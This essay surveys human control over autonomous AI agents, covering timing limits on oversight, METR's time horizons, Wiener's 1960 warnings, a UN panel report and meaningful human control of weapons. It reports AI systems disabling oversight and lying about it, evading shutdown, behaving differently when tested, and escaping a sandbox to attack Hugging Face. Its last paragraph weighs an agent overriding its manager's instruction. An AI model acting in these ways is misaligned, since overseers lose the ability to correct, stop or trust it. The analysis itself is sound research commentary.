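# Human control over autonomous, self-programming systems

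## What control, autonomy and self-programming mean

Human control over autonomous systems is people's ability to direct what the systems do, constrain how they do it, and stop them. The worry that people might lose this control is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on other systems, without anyone spelling out each step. Companies now use agents to write software, including software that goes into the next generation of AI models.

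### Three powers, and the time to use them

A manager who lets an agent answer her email directs it by telling it to reply to suppliers, keep its replies brief and promise nothing about prices. She constrains it by putting things out of its reach, such as the company's bank account, and stops it by revoking its password. The definition of loss of control in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI reflects a similar idea of control. It is the risk from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

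*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), however, reviews existing definitions and finds no consensus that a policymaker could work with. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control rarely say what control is. They define it by what a person can do, rather than by features of the machine. A person is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the outcome was not already certain, as the sunrise is. By this definition, the manager could hold all three powers over her agent and still not be in control, because her real goal was to keep the supplier. That is a fair point, but the three powers are easier to check against an actual incident, and most disputes about AI agents concern them.

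Chin and colleagues also borrow an idea from cybernetics, the study of how feedback regulates machines and organisms. Control is a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and any of these steps can fail or come too late. For example, a room can freeze even with a heater powerful enough for any winter if the thermostat reads the temperature only once a year.

So having a power and being able to use it in time are different things. A person can prevent a harm only if

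*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time the harm takes.*

Any one term can use up all the available time. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chin and colleagues recount that its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path, so the time ran out at the understanding stage. The same sum applies to a person's control loop. The manager who revokes her agent's password one minute after a disastrous email has used a real power, but it protects her only against later emails.

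Philosophers often ask for meaningful human control, which goes beyond these powers. It requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and that some person can fairly be held responsible for it.

### In, on and over the loop

The person's position relative to the loop determines which terms of that sum matter. Suppose a supplier writes to the manager asking to be paid two weeks early.

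When the manager is *in* the loop, the agent drafts a reply and sends it only after she approves it. When she is *on* the loop, the agent replies by itself while she watches, and she can pull a message back during, say, a ten-minute delay. When she is *over* the loop, she neither approves nor watches the replies, but sets rules in advance. The agent may agree to early payment below a certain sum, must refuse above it, and has to ask her if the supplier mentions a lawyer. On Fridays she reads a summary and adjusts the rules. Anticipatory oversight is control that people exercise before the system acts, by setting its goals, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop and ask.

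When she is in the loop, the timing condition is always met because no email can do harm before she has decided, but she has to attend to every message. When she is on the loop, her control depends on those ten minutes, which are enough if she is at her desk but no use if she is in a meeting. When she is over the loop, she has done the understanding and deciding in advance, which works for the cases she foresaw.

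Real arrangements mix these, and the practical question is often how many actions an agent may take between one check and the next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, offer a simple model. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct. Then a run of *L* steps is correct throughout with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. If the person wants that guarantee to stay above some target *τ*, the longest permissible run is

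*L\** = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* at 95 per cent and a target of 50 per cent, this gives 13 steps. If each email counts as one step, an agent with a guaranteed 99 per cent success rate per email can send 68 in a row before the guarantee of a clean batch drops below 50 per cent. For 95 per cent assurance, the manager has to check after every fifth email. These numbers are illustrative, and an agent that repairs its own mistakes later in the run will do better than the bound. But in any chain of steps where errors matter, even high reliability per step allows only surprisingly short stretches without a check.

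Li and colleagues add that the check cannot rely on the agent's record alone. If two runs leave exactly the same record, but the agent kept to its goal in one and strayed in the other, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. For example, if the agent logs that the supplier accepted a new date, the manager has to look at something other than the log to find out whether the supplier did.

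### Autonomy as a matter of degree

The word "autonomous" suggests to many people a machine with a will of its own, and *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) blames that suggestion for much public fear. The paper uses examples to develop a more modest meaning. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without human help, but it would be odd to call it autonomous, because the programmer fixed every step when writing it. The behavior of a program that buys shares in the best company on a list, however, depends on data that arrive while it runs. If two companies tie, a version that asks its user to choose is less autonomous than one that picks at random.

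On this account, a system becomes more autonomous as people intervene less while it runs and as the range of things it can do widens. A timer that waters a garden needs its owner to switch it off after rain, but a humidity sensor removes that chore. A robot with wheels and arms could tend every garden in the area. Johnson and Verdicchio point out a side effect that matters for control. Owners who no longer need to intervene stop watching, so they no longer know what information the robot has received and can't predict where it will be, even though it hasn't developed a will of its own.

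Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, uses the word in a more demanding sense, to mean control over oneself, and measures it on three scales taken from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent and not from an outside design, and how far the agent can examine and change them. Wheeler thinks that even a high score on all three falls short of full autonomy, which would require an agent to arrive at a life-plan of its own. For disputes over controlling present-day agents, it is enough to define autonomy as how much a system does, and for how long, without a person deciding or approving.

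### Three kinds of self-programming

Boden's scales show why self-programming is separate from autonomy. A system programs itself when it changes what governs its own behaviour, and a system can do a great deal on its own without making such changes. "Self-programming" covers three different things.

Learning can change a system's policy, which is whatever takes the system from a situation to an action. In present AI models, the policy is stored in a vast number of numerical settings. Johnson and Verdicchio describe robot arms that Google trained to open doors. The software added small random changes to each movement and kept the movements that worked best. The arms' behavior changed although nobody rewrote their instructions. An email agent that learns from its manager's corrections changes in the same way, and she cannot read the change in any line of text.

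A self-programming system may edit its own code or tools. An email agent, for example, might write a script to sort incoming mail, find that it misfiles invoices, and rewrite it. It might also rewrite its own standing instructions. People can at least read these changes, and they can restore the older version as long as the agent cannot alter the saved copy.

An agent can also help to build its successor, in which case the agent itself may stay the same and the change arrives with the next model. METR, a US research nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating how Anthropic uses its models in its own research. It found that human researchers remained in control and the models served largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which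 a system designs and develops its successor with no human intervention.

Self-programming can mean that a system changes its own policy, edits its own code, or writes code for its successor. People often confuse these, but they require different remedies. A company could freeze a model's policy at release and forbid it to edit its own code, and the model could still be writing most of the software for its replacement.

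### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They focus on the *active* form, in which the systems themselves undermine control, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. In a footnote they set aside the *passive* form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control gradually weakens. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is more specific about the passive form, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or leave themselves with no incentive to oversee them.

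If the email agent copied itself to another account on learning that the manager meant to switch it off, that would be an active attempt to escape control. Control can also be lost passively. The manager might read every draft in January, skim them in March and stop reading them by summer. A year later, nobody in the office would know what terms the suppliers had agreed to. She could still switch the agent off, but then nobody could answer the mail.

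Chin and colleagues don't use this pair of terms, but they best explain why the passive form counts as loss of control. People can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, for example, can no longer do what they set out to do, even though no machine has taken charge of them. This account is broad enough to include Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount against company policy, as a case of AI disrupting human control. Bengio and colleagues would class such an episode as a reliability problem. People who disagree about whether loss of control is already common or still hypothetical may well agree about the facts but define the term differently.

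For the active form, Bengio and colleagues look for three things: the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at the level required. The evidence then came mostly from laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it afterwards. That judgement was soon out of date. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts that later in the year OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate, and coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack was real rather than simulated, though it was not the irrecoverable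 scenario in the definition.

### How far autonomy has come

The best-known yardstick for autonomy is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

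*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time and *a* and *b* are fitted for each agent. The 50 per cent horizon is the *t* at which the curve crosses one half, that is, where *b* log *t* equals *a*.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, had a horizon of about 55 minutes, or about 20 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, according to the figures Li and colleagues cite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. GPT-5, added in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. From o3 to Mythos Preview, it doubled just over three times in about thirteen months, or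 about once every four months, though METR enlarged its set of tasks in between and the last value is only a lower bound.

On the day it added Mythos Preview, METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The likely reason is that METR had nearly run out of tasks that the strongest models fail, and it needs many of these to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. Without them, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

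That shape is in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The individual horizons are less reliable than the trend, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 16 hours into anything from 7 to 37.

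METR has since changed the tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work that horizons on real, messy research are far shorter than the benchmark implies, and that the gap is widening. METR partly agrees, conceding that its tasks are cleaner than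 most jobs and that agents score worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This matters particularly for control because an agent may return two days of expert work the same afternoon, and someone then has to decide whether it is right.

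People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether control can last. Some think it ends once people can no longer understand the machines, while others think designers can build it in. A third group thinks the human in the loop is often a formality, a fourth thinks ordinary engineering and institutions are enough, and a fifth wants people to limit the pace and degree of autonomy. They differ on four questions: whether people can check work done at machine speed, whether they can notice and stop a system in time, whether self-programming removes them from the process, and whether control depends on public understanding.

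## The view that control lapses when machines outrun human understanding

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave this view its classic form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a four-page article published in *Science* in May 1960 (Wiener, 1960). He opens by complaining that the man in the street believes a machine can never be original because nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. According to Wiener, the public concludes from this that people can interfere with the machine whenever they like.

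Wiener rejected this belief entirely and attributed it to an "imperfect understanding" of how modern machines work. Nineteenth-century machines supplied only power, but those of 1960 also did some thinking and communicating, so the old reassurance no longer applied. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that machines might get the upper hand and that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

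### Wiener's argument

Wiener concedes that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never comprehend. But they may take longer to comprehend it than it takes to act, possibly generations longer. Even a machine no cleverer than its owner can finish its task before he works out what it is doing, and by then his criticism is useless. Wiener compares the owner to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. People's understanding therefore has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

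Learning makes this harder, and Wiener's example is a program that IBM had developed to play checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives each possible move a score, such as

*score* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where each *f* measures some feature of the position, such as pieces gained or the freedom to move them, and each *w* is the weight the programmer gives that feature. The program plays the move with the highest score. Its style is rigid, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick again.

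A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and plays on with those. Tricks that used to beat it may then stop working. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program was markedly better than the man who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame and could only reweigh the features its programmer had supplied. Even so, he thought such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

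The programmer had lost "completely effective" control, though he could still switch the program off. He no longer had a working understanding of why it chose one move over another. Even if he printed out every weight, he could not explain its play in a particular game without retracing its calculations, which would take him far longer than the game.

Wiener then argues that to intervene, a person needs more than the power to stop the machine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, an owner may have a working switch but not know when to use it. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the stock of unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him.

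Wiener attributed the danger to two controllers working at very different speeds, and added that the trouble arises whichever of them is faster. The argument does not require the machine to be more intelligent than people, or to want anything. Wiener even expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking for a long time.

### The bottle factory with numbers

The bottle factory fails the timing condition. Wiener gave no figures for it, so the following ones are invented.

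Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells, at a cost of 20 cents each. Every day $2,000 disappears into the warehouse. The owner has $300,000 in reserve, so he is bankrupt after 150 days. He reads his accounts once a quarter and may take 90 days to notice. He needs another 20 to establish that this isn't a seasonal dip, 10 to decide what to do and 15 to wind down production:

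90 + 20 + 10 + 15 = 135 days < 150 days.

He survives with two weeks to spare. Now suppose a better program triples the surplus. His money lasts 50 days, and he goes bankrupt 40 days before the accounts reach him, although he has the same authority over the same switch. A daily stock count would save him by cutting the time to notice to one day, because noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping would then take 46 days (1 + 20 + 10 + 15). But if the surplus doubles again, his money lasts only 25 days, and even an immediate alarm would not save him, because understanding, deciding and stopping alone take 45 days.

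More generally, if the machine does its damage *k* times faster, the owner has 150/*k* days. Even if he notices at once, the other steps take 45 days, so he loses control when *k* exceeds 150/45, or about 3.3. Better monitoring is enough up to that speed, but above it he has to shorten the other steps or slow the factory down.

He could, for instance, put himself over the loop with a rule that winds down production when the warehouse is full. That would leave only noticing and stopping, which together would take 16 days, within the 25 days.

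Some harms do not build up gradually. Wiener's gravest case is a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring differs from what the country actually wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The harm would then happen so quickly that a person would have almost no chance to intervene.

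### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that to think otherwise is to believe in magic, or to believe that the human will is an illusion. Newspapers also covered the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from 1960 on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains pose no threat.

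Samuel's claim is nearly word for word the belief that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street. But Wiener objected mainly to what people inferred from it. Even if everything a machine does follows from what people put in, they may not know what will come out, or be able to find out soon enough to stop it.

A person can write a rule without foreseeing its results. One arithmetic rule is to halve a whole number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until reaching 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Whoever wrote the rule put all of that in, but hardly anyone would guess it from reading the rule, and the practical way to find out is to run it. Samuel was in the same position with his own program, which beat him even though he had put in its learning procedure.

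If, as Samuel argues, a machine's aims all come from people, nobody can excuse a disaster by saying that the machine wanted it. This leaves open whether the programmer is at fault or the owner who asked for maximum productivity. People also usually blame someone for a harm only if he could have foreseen it, or at least should have known that he was starting something he could neither predict nor stop. Blame therefore depends on foresight, and Samuel's reply offers little on that subject.

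The remark about genies also fails as an objection to Wiener, who told stories about magic mainly because magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that as a consolation payment after his son is killed by machinery at work. The paw doesn't need a will of its own for this to happen. Samuel's account of derived intentions fits the bottle factory just as well, since the ruinous stock results from carrying out the owner's instruction exactly.

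Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". That seems a fair verdict on the first twenty years, and people who repeat Wiener's warning today should admit that it was a poor guide to the 1960s and 1970s.

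But a record like that shows only that people could keep up with the machines then in use. In the same comments, Samuel criticises Wiener for having *underrated* computers in 1952 by failing to foresee how fast and complex they would become. In another version of the text, Samuel supposes that Wiener would have worried more had he seen the latest developments coming.

### From speed to power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this worry its best-known modern form when he asked how people can permanently keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose future depends on what a more intelligent species decides.

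This worry differs from the one about the bottle factory, because faster reactions or another hour's notice wouldn't help the gorillas. Wiener touched on the same problem when he compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman and ended up running his master's life.

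The answer to Russell's question depends on what "powerful" means. If it means being able to get one's way against opposition, then by definition nobody can keep power over something more powerful. If it means being better at tasks, the less capable party stays in charge in many cases. Shareholders dismiss managers who know the business far better than they do, and a child can switch off a chess program that would beat any grandmaster. So greater ability threatens control only where it brings both the capability and the propensity to undermine control, which Bengio and colleagues look for.

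If both conditions hold, the timing condition also becomes harder to meet. Wiener's factory did not hide the bottles, so the time the owner needed depended on him and his accounts, and he could shorten it by working faster or counting more often. A system that conceals what it is doing lengthens the time needed to notice a problem, and one that resists shutdown lengthens the time needed to stop it.

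### The UN panel's report

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel's 40 members published their first assessment in July 2026. Their *Preliminary Report* (2026) states that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that some already do. The panel's press release warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that "control is not guaranteed" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

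The panel's evidence for rapid growth in capabilities is mostly numerical. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel also cites the growth of METR's time horizons. It lists shortcomings in safeguards but has no comparable data on their progress. Developers largely design their own safety tests and decide which results to show governments. Nobody has yet turned human oversight into a requirement that an inspector could measure, and few existing governance instruments come with evidence that they work. The claim that safeguards lag behind capabilities is therefore an informed judgement, because people measure capabilities closely but barely measure safeguards.

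The most troubling item on the list is that some models can apparently tell when someone is testing them, and may behave differently as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of safe models pass a test and 30 per cent of unsafe ones do. A safe model is then three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass is some evidence of safety. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test and also pass it 90 per cent of the time, a pass is no evidence of safety. The developer, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, can then still act but lacks the information needed to know when to.

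It is less clear how far this has already happened. The panel reviews other people's research, and it reports that in laboratory studies, AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. For models that lie and cheat for the same purpose, it cites a 2024 survey, which is old for this field.

In one of the panel's case studies, from the spring of 2026, new models found software flaws that had survived decades of human review, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The panel worries that attackers could use the same skill faster than human teams can respond. But good tools can also help people respond faster. With the models' help, Mozilla went from 20 or 30 security fixes a month for its Firefox browser in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

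The panel mostly admits what it doesn't know. It writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may" lead to catastrophe, and it calls the risks from many interacting agents poorly understood. Its members broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. Its mandate excludes military uses, so it doesn't cover Wiener's gravest example.

The panel is equally cautious in its September follow-up brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which was prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. It declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

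The lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a better reason for concern than the absence of the guarantees the co-chairs speak of. Without a guarantee, the risk could be one in a million or one in three. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but they can estimate how likely it is to fall. By the panel's account, nobody can yet make such an estimate with any confidence for highly autonomous AI.

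The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make rules for AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This is the same timing condition, applied to a legislature over years instead of a factory owner over days.

### Which steps are logic and which are fact

Some of Wiener's steps hold whatever machines turn out to be like. People who can eventually understand something may not be able to understand it in time, and a switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The timing condition is true by definition. Samuel's reply doesn't refute any of these steps.

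The step from there to "people will lose control of AI" depends on factual assumptions, and the most doubtful is that people need to understand a machine to control it. Wiener moves rather quickly from not knowing how a machine reaches its conclusions to not knowing when to stop it. His factory owner only needed to count his bottles, which he could do without understanding the program. Most drivers don't know how their car's engine management works, but they brake in time because they can see the road. Not understanding the mechanism is dangerous mainly when the results are hard to see or arrive all at once, as in the nuclear case, because then the only early warning is in the machine's plans.

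The time people have to intervene also depends on how quickly the machine's actions cause harm, which may be much slower than the machine itself. A program that trades bonds in microseconds can lose money in microseconds, but one that designs a drug in an afternoon can't hurt a patient until somebody makes the drug and administers it, and each of those steps gives people time to intervene. Whether AI agents will mostly do work of the first kind or the second depends on how companies choose to use them. It also matters whether the harm is reversible. An owner who can melt down his surplus bottles and recover the cost can notice the problem late without a lasting loss.

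Wiener treats human slowness as more or less fixed, but the Firefox figures suggest that tools can make people faster at some of the work. If machines keep improving, and especially if they start to improve one another in what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, those tools would have to improve at least as fast, and people would have to be able to trust them.

If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, control depends on what they did before they switched it on. Wiener drew this conclusion himself, writing that they had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

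## The view that control can be designed into the system

Wiener concluded that people have to get a machine's purpose right before they switch it on. If he is right, much of the work of controlling a machine must be done by whoever designs and sets it up. Some people think this work can be done well. They accept that nobody can watch every step of a fast machine, but they think people can control it without doing so. Their central idea, meaningful human control, came out of an argument about weapons.

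### Control or judgement

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 it was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36 wanted humans, not computers, to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Kerstin Vignard, of the UN's disarmament research institute, liked the phrase because she found "control" more precise than "loop" and less passive than "judgment". She also thought it implied that a person is responsible for each attack.

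The United States frames its requirement in terms of judgment. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a valley for six hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds. Before launching it, she studies the valley and the drone's error rate and decides that the mission is lawful. She has exercised judgment, arguably at an appropriate level. But if a family takes shelter beside a launcher in the fifth hour, she has control only if the drone would hold its fire or she could make it do so.

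Liu and Xu report that the United States objects to "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. That's fair, though "appropriate" isn't a technical term either.

In early 2026 the difference became a commercial dispute. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but in February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, though he said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in using the models that way, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and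 Anthropic sued.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department's policy requires appropriate judgement, and the department decides what is appropriate. The Pentagon can also weaken the limit by rewriting the policy. Anthropic's limit would have held whatever the policy became, but it would have let a private company settle a question of military doctrine.

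Diplomats have not settled the question either. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 their expert group adopted a final report with elements for a future agreement, but left open the legal form of that agreement (Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*, 2026). Campaigners wanted the November review conference to grant a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

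CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord, binding or not, by 2028. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to consider a process outside the consensus rule.

### Tracking and tracing

Part of the problem was that nobody had worked out what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from cases in which a human is present but not in control. An operator who must press a button whenever a light comes on causes a weapon's launch, but he has no information that could lead him to decide against it. Another operator may have that information and still misjudge what the weapon can do.

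They take their idea of control from two philosophers of free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people are responsible for ordinary actions even though those actions have causes. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person needs *guidance control*. The process that produces her decision must respond to reasons, so that in enough circumstances she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. The process must also be her own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it.

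A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going out to help someone in the street fails the requirement of responsiveness, because he sees the reason to go but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the requirement of ownership, because she acts on somebody else's reasons. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because he knowingly chose a random process.

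Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same two conditions to it. They can do this because neither condition requires the whole process to take place inside one person's head.

*Tracking* is responsiveness applied to the machine. They define it counterfactually, borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If *R* is a reason for an action *A*, a system tracks *R* when

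- if *R* held, the system would do *A*;
- if *R* did not hold, the system would not do *A*.

Both statements have to be true across a good range of circumstances, not only those that happened to arise. How reliable the system has to be depends on what it is for.

High accuracy does not guarantee tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test contains photographs of 100 wolves, 96 of them in snow, and 100 huskies, 96 of them on grass. A program that detects only snow gets 192 out of 200 right, or 96 per cent, but it gets every husky in snow wrong. A weapon that picked out soldiers by some feature of the training ground could pass its tests in the same way.

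A weapon has to track both the relevant facts and the moral reasons of the people behind it. If children are near the target, it must detect them and change what it does in response.

*Tracing* corresponds to ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold her to account for it. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

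It matters that the same person understands both what the weapon can do and their own moral responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has meaningful control, even though the people in the organisation have all the necessary knowledge between them.

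This explains how a person who presses the button can lack control while someone far away has it. The operator watching for the light would press the button even if there were a strong reason not to fire, because he couldn't know about that reason. A commander who never touches the weapon may be in control if she confines it to a time and place where it will behave as she intends, understands how it could fail, and accepts that she will answer for it.

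Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, disagrees and thinks a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, by contrast, thinks following NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that distance doesn't matter in itself, but doubt that a procedure can supply the necessary understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the law where it would be used, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general may approve the deployment without being able to judge any of this.

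On this account, a weapon can also be under human control when it is used to commit a war crime. A commander may know that a weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers and use it anyway because that suits her. The weapon then does what she wants, and she is plainly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they think control is necessary for a system to be good, but not sufficient. The example shows that whether a system counts as controlled depends heavily on whose reasons it is supposed to track.

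### Whose reasons count

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons on a scale. *Proximal* reasons are close to the action, such as a driver's intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and further from the action, such as her plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still ignore that plan. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a version of the scale with the norms of society at the distal end.

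Herman Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires tracking *normative* reasons, which are the considerations that really count for or against an action. These can differ from a person's *motivating* reasons, which are the considerations that move her. Suppose a manager tells her email agent to pay a supplier after 60 days because she believes the contract allows it, when it actually says 30. Her mistaken belief gives her a motivating reason to wait, but she has a normative reason to pay sooner because of the contract.

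On this view, an agent that ignored the manager's instruction and paid on time would track the right reason, even though it would take away her power to direct it. An agent that pointed out the clause and asked her what to do would avoid this conflict, as long as there was time to ask.

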